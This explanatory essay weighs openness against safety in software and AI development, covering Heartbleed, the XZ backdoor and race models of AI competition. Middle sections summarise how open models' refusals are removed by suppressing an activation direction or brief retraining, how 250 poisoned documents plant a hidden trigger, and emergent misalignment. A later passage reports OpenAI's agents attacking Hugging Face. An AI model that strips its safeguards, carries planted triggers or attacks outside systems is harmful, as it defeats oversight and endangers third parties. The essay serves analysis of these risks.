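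Nobody reported the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL for two years, as OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed* notes. Millions of people depended on OpenSSL, but its core team was four volunteers. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* counts eleven developers in all, one of them full-time, and $2,000 in donations in the previous year. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, told the magazine CACM that visible code doesn't help if no one has the time or motivation to look at it. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation said of the major flaws of that period that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015).

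Heartbleed is therefore a clear case of code that many people could read but few did. It doesn't show that secrecy would have been safer, because a closed company could have made the same mistake, and outsiders would have had fewer ways to find and repair it.

The XZ backdoor of 2024 is more worrying for open projects because the attacker was a trusted contributor. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, then complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden backdoor. On some systems it would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote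 machines.

Jia Tan disguised the malicious code as test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged download but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look. Five weeks after the release, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, investigated, and found the backdoor. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

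Freund found the backdoor partly by luck, since he was not reviewing XZ, and a backdoor that ran faster might have spread much further. But he could trace the delay to its cause because he had the source code. A company can also hire a spy, as the cases of theft at AI companies suggest. But it can at least check an employee's identity and background, whereas Collin knew Jia Tan only through the Internet.

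### AI tools that search open code

With AI tools, finding a bug is becoming the easier part of the work, though Torvalds considered it the harder part. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project published twelve vulnerabilities, and the security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found them all. That same month Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source data-transfer program curl, ended its cash rewards for security reports because he was receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. A few months earlier he had praised researchers whose AI tools had found dozens of real faults in curl. AI tools can evidently help or overwhelm a maintainer, depending on how carefully people check the output before sending it.

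Such tools have plenty to find. Pebblebed (2026), an analysis on a company blog, traced bugs in the Linux kernel back to the changes that introduced them. Of the bugs that developers fixed in 2024 and 2025, 18 per cent were five to ten years old and 6.5 per cent were older. It also found that 69 per cent of bugs introduced in 2022 were found within a year, compared with none of those introduced in 2010, and attributes part of the improvement to automated testing tools.

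That comparison probably exaggerates the progress. It relies on a label that kernel developers adopted widely only after 2010, so it would miss many bugs they introduced and fixed in 2010. It also leaves out any bugs introduced in 2022 that nobody has found yet, and each new discovery will lower the 69 per cent.

Attackers can search the same code. They no longer need a restricted model, since Epoch AI used the downloadable GLM-5.3 in its attack on Firefox. Closed software offers some protection, because source code is easier to analyse than a finished program, but AI tools can examine finished programs too. Maintainers of open code can run the tools before each release, and so can any user who wants to help. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs* reports that the person who introduced a kernel bug fixes it about 30 per cent of the time, so other people fix the rest.

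Fixing flaws is now more likely to be the bottleneck than finding them. If AI tools find 20 real flaws a week in a project whose maintainers can fix 15, the backlog grows by 260 a year, and an attacker with similar tools can find many of the same flaws. Maintainers also do not reliably fix the worst flaws first. Kudrjavets (2026) found almost no connection between the severity of a Linux kernel vulnerability and how quickly developers patched it. Developers fixed newer versions sooner, while older versions kept unresolved flaws. More reviewers, human or AI, will do little for users of those older versions unless someone also fixes the flaws.

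### What secrecy protects

Security researchers were debating secrecy long before AI. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used." An encryption system can meet this standard because its security depends on a key, a small secret that users can replace.

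Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, since the attacker first has to work out how it functions. But they object to relying on secrecy. It doesn't remove flaws, and a developer who counts on nobody finding a flaw may feel safe leaving it unfixed. Secrecy also prevents other developers from learning from the mistake. Still, they do not recommend publishing every detail at once. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after allowing time for repairs.

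Kerckhoffs's principle is about attacks on a system, but much of the worry about AI is that people will use a working system to attack others. A company's filter against dangerous requests should hold up even against people who know how it works, so there is a good case for letting outsiders study its design. But if someone steals a model's weights, the owner has no key to change that would make the copy useless. The security tradition therefore gives good reasons to be open about safeguards and test results, but much weaker ones to publish the weights of a dangerous model.

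### From reading code to testing weights

Even a perfect review of an AI project's code would miss most of what matters about the model, because its behaviour depends on weights that nobody can read like a program. Outside reviewers need the weights, enough computing power to run them, and methods for testing what the model does.

A volunteer can read OpenSSL's code and spot errors for free, but running a model as large as Kimi K3 takes servers that a research group can afford and a casual reader can't. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than eight H200 processors can hold, so a reviewer would probably rent two servers with eight processors each. At $2.60 an hour per processor, that costs about $1,000 a day.

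Research on emergent misalignment is a good example of what outsiders can do with weights. Early in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including statements that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers used a service that OpenAI sold for customising its closed model, so this first discovery did not depend on open weights, though they also saw the effect in open models.

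Later that year, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same kind of behaviour in Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They compared the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless answers and found a consistent difference, which they could describe as a direction in the space of possible activity. Suppressing that direction removed much of the harmful behaviour, even in versions of the model they had trained on different data. This is closer to a laboratory demonstration than to a repair developers can rely on, but outsiders could not have done it without access to the model's internals.

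The same access lets people remove safeguards. Researchers showed in 2024 that suppressing another direction makes open models stop refusing dangerous requests. In August 2025, about a week after OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, the researcher Jack Morris published a version of the smaller one with much of its safety training undone. He trained it on ordinary web text for four days on eight H200 processors, adjusting the equivalent of 0.3 per cent of its weights. This would cost about $2,000 at the same rental price. Morris wanted to recover the model's original ability to continue any text, but his version would also help with illegal plans.

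A large pool of contributors could also include someone like Jia Tan, whose sabotage would be harder to detect in training data than in code. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to give a model a hidden trigger. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights. The trigger only made the model produce gibberish, and it is unclear whether more dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant. A project that accepts data from strangers would have to find such documents among millions, because it could not find the trigger by reading the weights.

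### Forks and pauses

An open project has no director who can order everyone to stop. Its maintainers can refuse new changes, but anyone with a copy can continue with their own fork. The unilateralist's curse described by Bostrom and colleagues therefore applies each time someone considers running the system, training it further or removing a safeguard.

Licences offer little help. Lambert explains that the standard definition of open source rules out discrimination against people or fields of use, so a licence that forbids weapons research is not open source. Some developers of open-weight models add conditions anyway, such as the security review that GLM-5.3's licence requires for companies above a $10 billion threshold. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms, and people planning a serious crime are unlikely to worry about a licence. Other licences require anyone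 who distributes a changed version to publish it on the same terms, but this generally doesn't affect a group that keeps its version private.

Supporters of openness reply that forks also protect developers and users. In 2010 many developers of the office program OpenOffice distrusted its new owner, Oracle, so they copied the code and started LibreOffice. Users of a closed program cannot do this if its owner begins to exploit them. The freedom to leave with a working copy is valuable to anyone who shares Hibbard's worry about a small group controlling AI, and it may make a project's leaders behave better even if nobody leaves.

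The rejoinder is that leaving a badly run project protects people only from using its software. Unlike an office program, which mainly harms its own users, a dangerous AI can harm people who never chose to run it, and building a better version elsewhere does not stop it. One such system may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Those who left could use their own AI for defence, so the disagreement depends partly on whether defence can keep up with attack. It also depends on takeoff speed, because LibreOffice's developers had years to make their version succeed, while a fork of an AGI project might have only weeks.

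People who leave an AI project also lose more than people who leave an ordinary software project. They can copy the code and weights but not the data centre. Without a data centre, they could run the current model but probably not train its successor.

### How far open pools have come

The leading open-weight models come from closed teams, so their success is little evidence of how well open contribution works. In 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open and called it the most capable American open-weight model. Three Chinese open-weight models did better on a test of coding tasks, according to an editorial in The Indian Express. None of these four models came from a volunteer project.

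Goertzel's OpenCog, which became a public project in 2008, is the longest-running attempt to build AGI with open contributions. Its developers later redesigned it as OpenCog Hyperon and released an early version in 2024. Neither version has come close to the general abilities of current language models. The shortfall may be due to OpenCog's technical approach or small budget as much as to its openness, so it is weak evidence against open contributor pools.

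Over a thousand researchers worked on BLOOM, released in July 2022, but they trained it on a single French public supercomputer. Of the current fully open projects that Lambert names, Marin comes closest to an open contributor pool. Anyone may propose an experiment or submit code, and the project publishes its failures as well as its successes. But it depends on donated computing power, so whoever runs the large experiments has to choose among the proposals.

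Other projects try to pool the hardware too. Processors in a data centre constantly exchange updates over connections much faster than home and office Internet lines. In distributed training, each site therefore trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine compressed summaries of their changes. In INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect organised in 2024, the sites did this about once every hundred steps. In March 2026, Covenant-72B reported a much larger run that anyone with suitable equipment could join without approval.

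A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, which gives these estimates:

| Model | Who supplied the computing power | Weights | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | One public supercomputer | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | About 30 contributors on several continents | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
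| Covenant-72B (2026) | Anyone with suitable servers | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |

Training Covenant-72B took about eight times as much computation as training INTELLECT-1, and slightly more than training BLOOM four years earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took about 70 times as much as Covenant-72B by Epoch AI's estimate, and leading developers have built much more capable models since. Unlike typical volunteers, Covenant-72B's participants supplied servers with eight data-centre processors each and earned cryptocurrency for their work, so the pool was open mainly to people who could afford to rent or buy such machines.

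## How openness and the number of rival projects affect caution

A project with a lead over its rivals can use some of that time for safety work. A developer six months ahead can test its system for four months and still finish first, but a developer one week ahead can't. Publishing code shortens the lead because rivals can skip work that the leader has already done. Having more rivals also tends to shorten it, because one of them is more likely to be close behind.

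### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this into a small mathematical model with these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
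- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *μ*, which earlier stood for a deployment rate, measures how much skill matters. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and a small one if they range from 0 to 10.

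Suppose there are two teams, *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1. Team A has a capability of 1.4 and team B has 1.0, so A's lead, Δ, is 0.4. Both teams know this. To win, B has to choose a safety level more than 0.4 below A's. If A chooses 0.5, B can win by choosing a level just under 0.1. B will do so, because at full enmity it prefers a small chance of its own success to letting A win. If A chooses 0.4, B can't win even with no precautions. A therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of a disaster is 60 per cent.

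With an enmity of 0.5, A can choose a safety level of 0.8 and still win. To beat A, B would have to lower its own safety level to 0.4, and winning would then be worth 0.4 to B. Letting A win is worth the same amount (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), so B gains nothing by cutting safety to win. The chance of a disaster falls to 20 per cent. In general, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity.

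Now suppose that A publishes its code and B's capability rises to 1.3. The lead shrinks to 0.1, and at full enmity the chance of a disaster rises from 60 to 90 per cent. Publication would have to reduce enmity to 0.25 to bring the risk back to 60 per cent. In this model, openness makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing discoveries to build trust, but they don't include the effect of sharing on the lead.

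### More teams, more hostility and more knowledge

The teams may know less about each other. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Team A would then choose 0.7. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), again up to 1. That is plausible in the early stages of research, when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

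| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

Additional teams usually raise the risk. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the risk rises because the two best teams are closer together. The average gap between them is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so with *μ* at 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The last two rows are an exception. There, skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, so only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

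The risk never falls when teams become more hostile to each other, nor does it rise when skill matters more. It is always lowest when teams are completely ignorant. Whether it is higher when teams know only their own capability or when they know everything depends on the circumstances. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if both know everything.

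Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied a similar race between states and found that revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. The two-team example shows the same pattern. With *μ* at 2 and full enmity, a team with a capability of 1.8 that knows nothing about its rival accepts a 10 per cent risk. If it learns that the rival is at 0.5, it can choose complete safety, but if it learns that the rival is at 1.7, it accepts a 90 per cent risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and his co-authors assume the extreme case, where the smallest lead guarantees victory.

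The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured *e* or *μ* for AI companies. The model also ends when the first team wins, so it leaves out misuse of published code and any dangerous AI that a slower team builds afterwards. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't make an agreement with the others. Precautions always slow a team down in the model, although a team that receives a good safety method from somebody else might be able to use it with little delay. The model also leaves out outside critics. Because of these omissions, it can't settle whether openness is good overall, but it does show why a close race is dangerous even when every team fears a disaster.

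### Newer models of the number of rivals

Economists have recently reached similar conclusions with different assumptions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

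They also find a critical number of companies above which companies keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A company that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but below that number they can also make it safer, because each company can do more safety work. Limiting every company's computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few competitors.

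Shared code may also make companies more likely to deploy too early. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), this is more likely when companies' technologies are similar, and companies that build on the same published code will have similar technologies. But a company may delay deployment to learn from its rivals' experiments.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. This is an argument against large leads, since a leader's caution may not help if a desperate follower takes the risks. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that when rivals are only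 moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable, a state that is behind will often not use a risky technology until it catches up. Helping such a state catch up could bring the danger closer. It therefore matters whether a follower can take dangerous risks while behind, and a laboratory game can't show whether AI companies could.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness by type

These models treat openness as a single thing, if they include it at all. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers each type of openness separately.

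| What the project shares | Short-run effect | Effect on the race | Effect on who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Current methods spread faster and products get cheaper | Closer, so the leader has less time to spare | A small group is less likely to control AI, and owners of hardware matter more |
| Scientific results | Researchers duplicate less work | Closer, unless the results would have spread anyway before the final stage | Similar to code, but a small team may supply the last missing idea |
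| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can plan ahead | Possibly fiercer | Governments can see when to take over a project |
| Safety methods | Outsiders can use and improve them | No clear harm if they reveal little else | Bostrom names none |
| Goals and governance | Outsiders can supervise the project | Milder, if rivals expect to share in its success | Projects with widely acceptable goals gain support |

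His main objection to sharing code and science is that the leader may lose the option of pausing. Some safety work may be possible only once the rest of the system is finished. If that work takes six months and several rivals are only weeks behind, a developer who stops to do it gives up the lead, perhaps to one who will skip it. A large lead also helps if safety makes the system worse. It could let a developer run a safe AI a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least for a while, which would not be possible in a close race.

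How openness affects the distribution of power depends on what is scarce. If everyone has the same code, those with the most computing power have the advantage, and they are mostly states and companies that are already rich. But if hardware is plentiful and only ideas are missing, openness helps small groups. Bostrom illustrates this with a deliberately simple formula. If each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate *r* per year, the chance that a group of *n* finds it within *y* years is 1 − e^(−*rny*), and the chance that the group finds all *k* necessary ideas is (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*.

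If each researcher finds a given idea at a rate of 0.01 per year, one researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding it within ten years, and a group of ten has a 63 per cent chance. If development is closed and an AI needs five ideas, the group is about 13,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If everyone has published and only one idea is missing, the group is less than seven times as likely to find it. Openness can therefore prevent a large company from monopolising AI, but it can also let a tiny group win by finding the final idea.

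Some people hope that many AIs would keep each other in check, but Bostrom doubts that this would protect humans. He points out that competition among *Homo sapiens* did little to protect the other human species. If developers all started from the same published code, their AIs might also share a flaw.

He does see openness as having benefits for safety. A developer gets constant feedback on whether its system works but much less on whether it is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Outsiders can correct this, and those who volunteer may care more about the public good than about the company's products. However, safety researchers already publish much of their work, so general openness might speed up capabilities work more than safety work.

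Publishing code long before advanced AI arrives does little to shorten the final lead, because the code would probably have spread by then anyway. A project could start open and close later, but then nobody could rely on its openness as a promise to share AI's benefits. For example, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, but within five years the company was keeping GPT-3's weights private.

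How to judge openness and competition overall depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so people who care mainly about those now alive have a strong reason to want the benefits of AI sooner. People who give equal weight to future generations will usually care more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe. From this longer-term view, Bostrom concludes that closer competition is probably bad for safety. He thinks partial openness looks desirable, with outsiders contributing to safety work and supervising a project's plans and goals. He calls these conclusions tentative.

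His recommendation is easier to follow for goals than for safety methods. A method that makes a model follow instructions also makes the model more useful, so publishing the method may help rivals sell a better product.

### How openness might calm a race

Defenders of openness can use the same formula, *s* = Δ/*e*, by focusing on *e*, the enmity between teams. Competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. Bostrom thinks that a firm commitment to openness could create this kind of goodwill. Openness also makes a monopoly less likely, which better safety work can't do.

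But a company can reduce enmity without publishing code. Bostrom suggests that developers own shares in each other or start joint research ventures. Another option is a windfall clause, an advance promise to share extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the version of the race model in which everyone knows everything. In that version each team's expected value is

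(average safety) × (1/*n* + (1 − *e*)(*n* − 1)/*n*).

With two teams and *μ* at 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises average safety from 0.58 to 0.77 and doubles each team's expected value from 0.29 to 0.58. The leader also keeps its lead. The difficulty is that a rival has to trust the winner to pay even after it has the most powerful technology in the world.

Sharing can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement if both sides do better by keeping it. When the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. A leader who has already published everything has nothing left to offer. For AI, such a bargain would also require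 discoveries that are valuable to the follower but don't help it build the forbidden system, and these may be hard to find.

Openness can increase the number of serious competitors. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* thinks open models probably reduce the profits companies can expect from racing but give governments more strategic reasons to race. A government that thinks it is hopelessly behind may spend its money on other protections. If an open model then brings its researchers close to the leaders, the government may decide that a large AI programme is worthwhile.

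### Why followers publish more than leaders

Companies rarely publish for the good of the world. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source*, ask when publishing helps a developer win. In their model, a developer that opens its work makes more progress through outside contributions, better recruitment and a better reputation, but its competitors also gain from reading the work. Each developer wants to maximise the difference between its own progress and that of its best competitor, so it opens its work if doing so would raise its own progress more than the best competitor's.

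Suppose three developers have progress scores of 10, 6 and 5. If the leader publishes, it gains 2 points, the second developer gains 1 and the third gains 4. The scores become 12, 7 and 9. The third developer overtakes the second, and the lead shrinks from 4 points to 3, so the leader does not publish. If the third developer publishes, it gains 2 points, while the leader, which has little to learn from it, gains half a point. The gap between them falls from 5 points to 3.5, so the third developer publishes.

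This matches the pattern in 2026, when the strongest models were closed and companies slightly behind published their weights. The match only weakly supports the model, because Mladenovic and colleagues designed it to explain decisions of this kind and because the companies that are behind have other motives. Commey lists several, such as making a competitor's product less valuable or getting others to adopt the company's own technical standard, while other people bear the harm from misuse. Conversely, a company that profits from restricting access may restrict it more than is good for society.

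In the model, a follower's reasons for publishing may disappear if it takes the lead, which is worrying for anyone who relies on its openness. A government could pay developers to publish, but it would first have to decide whether it wants more openness. Mladenovic and her co-authors measure social benefit by total scientific progress, so they count every useful publication as a gain, but in a dangerous race faster progress may be the problem. They also allow partial openness, such as publishing only the weights, and prove that a stable combination of choices then always exists, though that combination is not necessarily safe.

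### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* tested whether the leading AI companies would give up part of their lead. Besides embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept, it proposed coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic did not commit on its own to either coordination or global cooperation. ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

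Accepting evaluators takes away little of a company's lead, so it is weak evidence that the company would be willing to slow down. Cynics may also suspect that leaders call for rules to hold back competitors. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an article about the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, offers a less cynical explanation that still relies on self-interest. A company may want rules for everyone because it would like to be more careful but would fall behind if it were careful alone. In the same model, one company's credible promise to go slower leads its rivals to slow down as well.

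But the promise has to be credible. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, companies want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the others will give up first. Evaluators could help if they were allowed to confirm to other companies that a training run had stopped.

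OpenAI gave up some time in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Two weeks is about a ninth of the four months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones on average in Epoch AI's data. Both decisions followed serious problems with OpenAI's own systems, so they show that a leader can stop when it has a concrete reason, but not that it would stop for a danger nobody had yet observed.

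Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and his co-authors predicted. If several companies adopt the same policy and none has a significant lead, none will pause.

A company acting alone is constrained mainly by its nearest closed competitor. Another company matched Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability within about three weeks of its announcement, so even a one-month pause could put the company behind. If the leading American companies slowed down together, they could be treated as a single team, and what would matter is their lead over Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and other developers outside the agreement. A four-month lead would allow a short joint pause for testing, but not the six months in Bostrom's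 example.

This estimate may be too pessimistic, because followers learn from the leaders' products and would probably slow down if the leaders released nothing new. If their progress fell to half its usual speed, they would need eight months to close a four-month gap. The published figures also leave out any extra lead that companies have in unreleased models. But a follower with enough chips might keep going at full speed.

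Governments could extend the agreement to the followers, but the followers would have to see joining as in their own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models countries that choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A country that is confident of winning has more reason to race than one that is unsure who will win or whether superintelligence is possible. Open models may make the leader less confident, which could favour a pause, but they also give more countries a realistic chance of winning. In late September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. Without such an agreement, the leading companies can slow down only as much as their existing lead allows.
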